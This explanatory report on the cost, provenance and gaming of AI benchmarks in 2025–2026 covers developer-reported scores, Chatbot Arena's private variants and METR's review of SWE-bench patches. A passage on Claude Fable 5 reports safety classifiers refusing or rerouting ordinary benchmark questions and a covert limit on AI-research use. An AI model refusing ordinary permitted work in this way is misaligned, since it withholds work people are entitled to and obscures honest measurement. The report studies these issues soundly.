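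The cost per task also moved in both directions in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' combined index at $1.04 a task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 set a record on the index at $3.76 a task, 20% more than Fable 5 cost on the same version. Anthropic had cut the price of reusing stored text by 75%, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Harder tests cost more. On the long office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 cost $17.79 a task and Fable 5 cost $22.30.

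Waiting would make many of these runs affordable, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely testing may cost millions of dollars a year. Early results matter because an ability that is expensive to test when it first appears may soon be cheap enough for many people to use.

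### Models that refuse test questions

Testers can pay to run a benchmark and still not get a usable score. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. A flagged request either got no answer or went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some ordinary benchmark questions triggered the classifiers, so outside testers had to decide how to score those questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares their choices.

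Artificial Analysis counted the answers from Opus 4.8, which took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores both with and without Opus 4.8's answers. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with those answers included, which put it in second place, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong, which put it in 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable 5's place. The higher score is a fair guide to what a customer with the substitute enabled would get, but neither score measures Fable 5's own ability in science, since the lower one mostly reflects how often the classifiers stepped in.

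Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives a separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help. This removes the other model's work from the score, but it also changes the test, since the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the ones the classifiers flagged.

ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, did not publish a verified score for Claude Fable 5 at launch. ARC Prize requires model providers to retain none of its data, to keep its test questions private, but Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's use for AI research, but had dropped that policy by the day after launch. Testers could not correct for the limit while it was secret.

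These problems have since become easier to manage. Claude Opus 5, released in July, no longer hands over biology and chemistry questions to another model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Evaluation software from the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, lets users name a substitute model and see why a classifier refused a request. But Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* still lists classifiers for its Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so testers still have to report how they handled refusals. Testers can also run short of time. ARC Prize had time to run its newest benchmark at only one of Claude Opus 5's reasoning settings, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

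### Who can check a developer's score

Academics who create a benchmark only need to pay to test a few models for their paper. If the benchmark catches on, developers will pay to run it on their own models. High costs therefore threaten academics' ability to check results more than their ability to influence developers.

Independent results were already scarce when Kapoor and colleagues began. Only two of their nine benchmarks had been used to test four or more of the listed models with the same scaffold. Their project relied on grants and free use of OpenAI's models, so a company whose models they were testing helped fund it. By April 2026 they had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Gundlach and colleagues think high costs have encouraged the rise of private testers such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford many more runs but publish only part of their data.

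Developers testing their own models can choose the scaffold, amount of reasoning and number of attempts that suit those models, and these choices affect the score. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold built for software work beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons using the same models. If no outsider can afford to retest a model under the same conditions as its competitors, the developer's own score is the only one available.

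## Which benchmarks developers report and who wrote them

Developers that test their own models decide which scores to publish, and the leverage argument depends on those scores including some from academic benchmarks. The most detailed evidence comes from the blog posts and press releases that announce new models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025, and found 231 different benchmarks.

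### What 11 developers reported in 2025

The 11 developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The group includes developers that are not at the frontier. Of the 139 models, only 35 were closed, meaning that customers had to use them through the developer's own service or its partners. Most of the others were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bohacek disclosed in the paper that he used to work at Google DeepMind.

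The researchers read only the announcements, not the model cards and system cards, the longer documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. Announcements show what a company wants the public to notice, so they are a good place to look for scores it cares about. But a company may work hard on a test it never advertises, or advertise a good score it got without trying. The announcements for 27 of the 139 models included no benchmarks.

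Simply counting mentions would favor the benchmarks preferred by companies that release many models. Baack and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of developers that reported a benchmark by the number of releases in which it appeared, and took the square root. A benchmark that nine companies report once each scores √(9 × 9) = 9, which ranks it above a benchmark that one company reports in 36 releases, which scores √(1 × 36) = 6.

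The most popular benchmark by this measure was AIME 2025, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. It is the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can grade it instantly, and the contest supplies 30 new questions every year. Because there are only 30 questions, the score of a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps that companies advertise.

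Mentions dropped quickly further down the list. The tenth most reported benchmark appeared in 24.5% of the announcements, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

### Who built the 15 most popular benchmarks

The table sorts the top 15 benchmarks by origin. It also gives each benchmark's rank among closed models, because the strongest models are mostly closed.

| Overall rank | Benchmark | Rank among closed models | Builder | Origin |
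|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | 3 | Mathematical Association of America | School competition |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | 1 | New York University | University-led |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | 14 | Berkeley, MIT and Cornell | University-led |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | 16 | Waterloo, with other universities | University-led |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | 5 | Mathematical Association of America | School competition |
| 6 | MMMU | 2 | Waterloo and Ohio State, with others | University-led |
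| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | 4 | Princeton and Chicago, then OpenAI | Mixed |
| 8 | SimpleQA | 7 | OpenAI | Industry |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mixed |
| 10 | MMLU | 35 | Berkeley, with other universities | University-led |
| 11 (tie) | MATH | 24 | Berkeley, with Chicago | University-led |
| 11 (tie) | MMMLU | 8 | MMLU's authors, then OpenAI | Mixed |
| 13 (tie) | Aider Polyglot | 8 | The makers of Aider, a coding tool | Industry |
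| 13 (tie) | IF-Eval | 24 | Google | Industry |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | 18 | Students at Harvard and MIT | School competition |

University authors led six of the 15 benchmarks. Three more have mixed origins. OpenAI organized the review behind SWE-bench Verified and commissioned translations of MMLU's questions for MMMLU. Humanity's Last Exam is a joint project of a nonprofit and a company that sells training data and evaluations, but many of its question writers are academics.

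The academic share depends heavily on the definition of "academic". Counting SWE-bench Verified and MMMLU as academic raises it to eight of 15, or 53%. Also counting HMMT, a contest for school students written by university students, raises it to nine, or 60%. Some of GPQA's authors also held positions at the AI companies Cohere and Anthropic, and excluding every benchmark with a company author would leave at most five, or 33%. Leaving the school competitions out of the total, because nobody wrote them for AI, gives six of 12, or 50%.

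Eight is the most useful count for judging leverage, because academics had already decided what the tests would cover before OpenAI improved SWE-bench and translated MMLU. Three of the 15 most popular benchmarks are school competitions, which were written to challenge teenagers and required no work from AI researchers. A test can evidently become an industry standard even if nobody intended it to influence AI.

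Academic benchmarks were less prominent among closed models. Universities led only two of the nine highest-ranked benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMMU (a set of college-level questions with images). Two others, SWE-bench Verified and MMMLU, contain academic material. LiveCodeBench, which some developers present as a test of reasoning instead of coding, ranked first among open-weight models but 14th among closed ones. MMLU-Pro ranked second and 16th respectively, and MMLU sixth and 35th. The lower ranks depend on a handful of announcements, so the exact positions mean little. Still, much of the popularity of academic tests in 2025 came from developers of open-weight models, who were usually some way behind the frontier.

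Developers' location also affected how often they reported benchmarks from university groups. MMMU was the second most reported benchmark among Western companies, after GPQA Diamond, but ranked 30th among Chinese companies. MMLU-Pro ranked second among Chinese companies and seventh among Western ones.

### Where benchmark authors work

Baack and colleagues counted individual authors, roughly 2,400 across all 231 benchmarks. Of these, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia, with most of the rest at nonprofits. Industry's lead over academia is larger among newer benchmarks.

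| Benchmarks | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All 231 | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| Published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Reported by Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% |
| Reported by Western developers, published in 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Reported by Chinese developers, published in 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% |

A sector's share of benchmark authors can differ widely from its share of benchmarks. If four university teams of five people each write a benchmark, and a company team of 20 writes a fifth, half of the authors work in industry, but universities wrote four of the five benchmarks. Author counts also give no extra weight to the people who had the idea, or to benchmarks that many developers use. About 8% of authors had more than one affiliation, most often at a university and a nonprofit, largely because many researchers at the Allen Institute for AI also have university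 posts.

The table may not show a decline in academic benchmarks, although Baack and colleagues describe it as one. The announcements they studied all come from 2025, which they acknowledge is too short a period to study broader trends. The older benchmarks in the data are the ones that companies still found worth reporting years later, while those from 2025 include many that companies will soon drop. If tests written by companies go out of use faster than academic ones, the newest tests in any single year's announcements will have a higher share of industry authors than the older tests, even if the share for new tests stays the same from year to year. Telling the two explanations apart would require announcements from several years.

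Developers created or helped create 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then reported their own models' scores on them. OpenAI reported ten of its own. Of the 36, 19 date from 2025, as do about 65 of all 231, so developers' own benchmarks make up about 29% of those from 2025 and 10% of the older ones. This difference is large, but a company might well promote its own test for a few months and then stop reporting it.

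A company that writes a test for its own model can pick something the model already does well, but it may also have a better reason, such as a product that no existing test covers. Competitors' use of the test is some evidence of its quality. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, ranked sixth among the benchmarks reported by Chinese developers, who had no reason to favor OpenAI. Academics therefore compete for space in announcements with companies that have more money and sometimes write tests that the whole industry wants.

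### How few benchmarks spread

Most of the 231 benchmarks never became a common standard. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were reported by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Of the benchmarks Western developers reported, 70.3% were reported by only one Western developer. The equivalent share for Chinese developers was 64.7%. Both shares are higher than the overall figure because a benchmark reported by one Western and one Chinese developer has two users overall but only one in each group.

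Models are hard to compare when developers report different benchmarks. This also limits a benchmark's influence, because companies don't compete on a test that only one of them reports, although it may still matter within that company.

Developers pick up new tests quickly. Of the benchmarks they reported in 2025, 71.9% were from the previous three years, including 28.1% from 2025. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 and was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year. Baack and colleagues name SWE-bench Verified as the most widely adopted test of 2025, but OpenAI had released it in August 2024, so its rise was less sudden than it appears in their chart.

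*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using 267 documents about the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta from January 2023 to October 2026. These include the system cards and technical reports that the study of 2025 announcements left out. The paper counts different versions of a test as one benchmark and excludes exams written for people, leaderboards and internal tests without a public description. Of the remaining benchmarks, 166 were reported by at least two of the five companies.

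Two of the paper's four authors work for Mercor, a company in the benchmark business. The paper argues that the field needs a new kind of benchmark that tests how well AI handles the workings of an organization, and Mercor could profit if readers agree. This is a reason for caution about the argument, but it has little bearing on the count of which tests appear in other companies' documents. The paper does not sort the 166 tests by who built them.

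Barres and colleagues compared the benchmarks that companies report with those that academic conferences recognized. They used a language model to sort about 66,000 papers from six leading conferences between 2023 and 2026, and found 6,181 whose main contribution was a benchmark, dataset or test environment for evaluation. The conferences had selected 321 of these for a talk, a spotlight or an award. Only 13 of the 321 were also among the 166 benchmarks that the companies reported or the 106 that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis track. The companies' list overlapped much more with the benchmarks tracked by those two organizations, since the paper's totals imply that 58 of the 106 were on it.

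At most about 2.7% of the 6,181 papers produced a benchmark that two of the companies reported. That figure assumes all 166 reported benchmarks came from these papers. The true share must be lower, because some well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, are older than the papers in the collection, and others never appeared at a conference.

A group that sets out to influence frontier developers has better prospects than the 2.7% limit suggests. Many conference benchmarks address a narrow scientific question and were never candidates for a product announcement. Papers from 2026 have had little time to spread, and a test that only one company reports doesn't count. Still, at 2.7%, researchers write about 37 benchmark papers for each one that succeeds by this measure. If the papers cost about the same to produce, academia as a whole spends about 37 times the cost of a single benchmark for each success.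 SWE-bench was cheap, but its cost doesn't include the money spent on benchmarks that didn't succeed.

### The benchmark tables of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the headline tables had changed almost completely. Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 14 tests, and only Humanity's Last Exam is from the 2025 top 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, has 40 rows of results and includes two of the top 15, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond.

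SWE-bench Verified disappeared from these tables only recently. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a comparison from the companies' documents that included Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% on the benchmark. That score came from a system card, which has room for far more tests than a product page. A benchmark can stay in the technical documents for some time after a company stops advertising it.

The next table shows who built some of the main tests and the score each company published for its own model. A dash means that the company's table leaves out the test. Neither company's table is organized by who built the tests.

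| Benchmark | Builder | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 or 2.1 (using a computer) | University of Hong Kong, with others | 89.3% (2.1) | 72.6% (2.0) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | Stanford and the nonprofit Laude Institute, with others | 74.6% | 64.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | New York University | – | 96.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | National University of Singapore, with others | – | 92.7% |
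| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 41.3% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | Epoch AI | – | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | ARC Prize | – | 99.9% |
| AutomationBench (business software) | Zapier | 51.4% | 41.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | Artificial Analysis | 66.1% | – |
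| BrowseComp (web research) | OpenAI | – | 91.5% |

Universities still contribute, mostly tests of agents, but nonprofits and companies that don't train frontier models now have a large role too. Zapier, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* identifies as the maker of AutomationBench, sells software for automating office tasks, so it has its own reasons to want AI developers to work on those tasks. Anthropic does not name the builders of the other tests on its page, such as FrontierCode, RoboDojo and a protein design task. At least two of the 14 tests on the page have university roots, but the page does not show how many do in total.

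At least 13 of the 40 rows in OpenAI's table, about a third, are its own tests. OpenAI labels eight of these "internal," and the others include BrowseComp and a test of health advice. Outsiders can't repeat the internal tests or build a rival model to beat them, so these rows do little to spur competition between developers. The 2025 announcements had no safety tests. This table has six rows on alignment, but OpenAI labels four of them internal.

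Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables have only five benchmarks in common, and the companies used different versions of two of them, FrontierCode and OSWorld. Where both used the same test, readers can check one company's figures against the other's, and the figures mostly agree. Both companies report that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports 68.1% for OpenAI's model, higher than the 64.6% that OpenAI published.

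Anthropic's comparison also includes scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven of its 14 tests. Carbon is a later model than Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on one of the seven tests, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic published this result, which suggests that it doesn't choose tests only because it wins them. Leaving out a benchmark that customers and competitors follow may look worse than coming second on it.

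A benchmark can also keep the same name in these tables while its builders do a lot of work to update it. Anthropic reported version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench for Claude Fable 5 in June. Claude Opus 5 was tested on version 3.0 in July, and OpenAI used version 4.0 in September. OSWorld's builders likewise replaced their original tasks with a new set. A university group that wants developers to keep reporting its benchmark has to keep writing tests after the paper is finished, even though academic careers reward this later work less.

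Some benchmark builders also produce the official scores. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), Google used verified results from ARC Prize for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series. It took Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam from Scale AI's leaderboard, but calculated Deep Think's score itself. A builder that runs every new model can test them all under the same conditions and catch developers that exaggerate their scores, but many university groups cannot afford to do this.

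## How a reported score becomes a training target

A developer that plans to publish a benchmark score has a reason to raise it before release. Apart from training on the test items themselves, which is contamination, it has four main ways to do so:

1. It can train many versions of a model, or try many mixes of training data, and keep whichever scores best.
2. It can buy or build training tasks that resemble the test.
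3. It can give the model practice in the test's format, such as four-option multiple choice.
4. It can test several finished variants, or several scaffolds, and publish only the best result.

Each method runs into Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also gives the better-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone aims at a benchmark, scores rise mainly because models get better. Once companies compete on it, scores can rise for other reasons too, so the same score is weaker evidence of ability, and how much weaker depends on the method. Practice at fixing thousands of bugs may make a model better at fixing bugs, but publishing the luckiest of ten results raises the reported score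 without improving the model.

### Choosing checkpoints and data by score

Developers can compare checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training, and data mixes, which are the proportions of web pages, code, books and other text that a model learns from. According to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), Google and Meta chose the data mixes for their Gemma and Llama 3 models by comparing mixes in extensive experiments guided by benchmark scores. So a public test can shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data.

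Choosing the version with the best score improves the model if that version really is the best, but part of its lead is usually luck. Suppose ten versions each have a 50% chance of solving each item in a 500-item test. Each score then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true level, so the winner should score about 53.4%. If the developer runs the winner again, it should get about 50%.

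The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, but it is much larger on a short test. The last two columns assume a true level of 50%.

| Equally able versions | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | On 500 items | On 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points | 14 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.5 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.0 points | 21 points |

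A competitor with a true level of 52% and only one attempt would, on average, score lower than the luckiest of the ten versions on either test.

In practice the versions differ in ability. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of one point. On the 500-item test, the best of ten would score about 3.8 points above the average version, but only 0.6 points of that lead would be real. On a 5,000-item test the lead would be 1.9 points, of which 1.3 would be real. Choosing by score does improve the model, and with a longer test the real gain is larger and the score overstates it less.

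The same arithmetic applies when a company decides which finished variant to publish. Choosing among scaffolds is slightly different because a good scaffold can make an agent more useful. Customers benefit only if they can use that scaffold too.

### Practicing the format

In late 2023, developers began to mention new training practices in their technical reports. The developers of the open models Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo added instruction data, meaning sample requests with good answers, to the first and largest stage of training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some training text to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call any such use of knowledge about a test "training on the test task." They wanted to know how much it affects scores, though they don't consider it cheating.

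They tested 56 open models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared models trained before and after November 2023 by fitting this equation:

accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the threshold below which models only guess, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

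The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. Before MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and before GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained far more from this, so the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also recreated the original gap by giving the training only to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

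Another experiment separated skill at the multiple-choice format from knowledge. It used cloze evaluation, which measures the probability a model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in this format, but when the same items were rewritten as multiple-choice questions, they led by 12 and 11 points. On MMLU, switching to the cloze format reduced their lead from 7 points to less than one. The newer models were better at choosing a letter but didn't seem to have more knowledge. Memorized test items are an unlikely explanation, since the questions were the same in both formats.

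The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn some mathematics as well as the format, so equal scores after that training don't show that the newer models were no better at mathematics beforehand. The study also covers only open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so it provides little direct evidence about the strongest closed models.

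Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or prevent this kind of preparation. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them, although outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model.

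### Building tasks that resemble the test

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. A check like this can catch copied questions, but a new task that requires the same skills should pass it.

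Companies also spend heavily on training material. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in 2026 and Handshake's revenue from AI training had nearly reached that level by April. Mercor and its competitors Surge and Scale AI help developers refine models after the main training run. These revenues show how much developers will pay for human expertise, but they don't measure how much of the material imitates a benchmark.

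Practice on similar tasks is the most likely of the four methods to improve a model's ability. If training on SWE-bench-like bugs also makes a model better at fixing bugs in other projects, the company's pursuit of a high score has produced a better product. One way to find out is to test the model on something it did not practice, as Singh and colleagues did with training data from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote.

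### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site has no fixed set of items, so it isn't strictly a benchmark, but developers compete for places on its leaderboard much as they do on benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they announce models, according to The Next Web. Arena says users had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

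The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *π<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability that it beats model *j* at *π<sub>i</sub>*/(*π<sub>i</sub>* + *π<sub>j</sub>*). The published score is a logarithm of the strength. Ignoring ties, voters should prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time if it leads by 100 points, and about 52% of the time if it leads by 17.

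Singh and colleagues audited the leaderboard using records of about two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the site, and the rest worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They began the audit after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's open-weight models less often than closed ones.

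A developer that runs its own model can record every request the site sends to it, so the developer collects more useful data when its model appears more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Old requests are a good guide to future ones because users repeat themselves. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

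To measure the effect of training on such data, the team fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on training sets with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The team then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
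| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate and slightly lowered the MMLU score. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model adapts to one test at the expense of general quality. However, MMLU is a demanding check, since few people would expect practice with chat requests to teach a model law or medicine. A company whose customers ask questions like those of Arena users would still have benefited from the training.

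Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment did not show what would happen on their leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with the Arena's rankings. But that correlation was measured on existing models and might not hold for one trained specifically for this kind of request.

### The private variants of Llama 4

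The site also let developers test unreleased models under code names, and it published a score only for the model they released. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, and Google tested ten. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. The team found none from academic laboratories.

Meta tested its variants shortly before it released Llama 4. In early April one of the released models, Maverick, reached second place, which confused users who thought it was worse than some models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a possible explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get. If so, even real improvements in the tested version didn't benefit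 people who used the released one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of how much a company can gain by testing many variants. The simulated gain is about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The team's experiment on the real site is more informative. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

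Arena's operators disputed much of this. They said the simulated gain depended on an amount of variation the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They calculated that a company testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. They also said the error margins of the two identical entries overlapped. A policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many variants as the site had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

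The operators are right that a 17-point difference between identical models is within the margin of error, but choosing the best of many scores exploits that error. The margins in the experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. The operators are also right that the excess fades. If the winner receives as many votes after selection as it had before, about half of the excess disappears. But a company probably gets most of its publicity at launch, before many of the new votes arrive.

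The operators also argued that private tests help companies find their best models, which is true when the variants really differ. The programmer Simon Willison thought the site's first statements avoided the main objection. If a company can hide all but its best score, it has an incentive to game the ranking, and the public loses useful information about how well its other attempts did.

Arena promised to state that every developer may test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, the site would also mark the score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. These changes deal with much of the statistical problem, but they did not include publishing the scores of withdrawn variants, which was Singh and colleagues' first recommendation.

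### From university project to company

By then Chatbot Arena had also become a company. Its leaders, the Berkeley researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang and their professor Ion Stoica, incorporated it in April 2025, the same month that *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. In September the company began selling detailed analyses of users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. According to LMArena's announcement, the University of California's investment arm was one of the two lead investors. LMArena shortened its name to Arena later in 2026.

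Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, although customers pay by usage and have not committed to spending that much over a full year. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its founders now have far more money for evaluation than a university group could expect, but they earn some of it from the companies they rank. This gives them a reason to keep those companies happy, though the rankings would lose their value if the public stopped trusting them.

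### What a higher SWE-bench score bought

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests is good enough for the projects it is meant to fix. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The agents used five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they accepted it or requested changes as they would in their normal work.

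METR generally asked maintainers to review only patches that had passed the automated tests, and counted the others as rejected. To check this shortcut, it also showed them 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks.

Maintainers can be strict or disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

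Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Opus passed the automated tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many now failed on code quality instead. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. Higher scores thus came with real progress, but the progress was not proportional to the increase in scores.

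If companies were increasingly training models to satisfy the tests, Goodhart's law would predict a widening gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' scores. METR found only weak evidence of this. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may not have widened. A simpler explanation for a constant gap is that SWE-bench's tests never measured code quality.

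METR does not claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old, the projects' usual automatic checks were unavailable, and maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. METR used only one scaffold, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025, well before Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on the benchmark. The study shows that a score of 60% did not mean a model could finish 60% of such jobs unaided, but the size of the gap today is unknown.

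### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Few benchmarks have had a check like METR's, which compares the score directly with the judgment of people who do the work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark builders deal with construct validity. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

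Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its builders intended. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures describe what builders reported, and a valid benchmark can have a poor paper. The specialists' judgments were also difficult, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most conference benchmarks never appear in a frontier developer's announcement, so the review is a better guide to academic practice than to the tests companies target.

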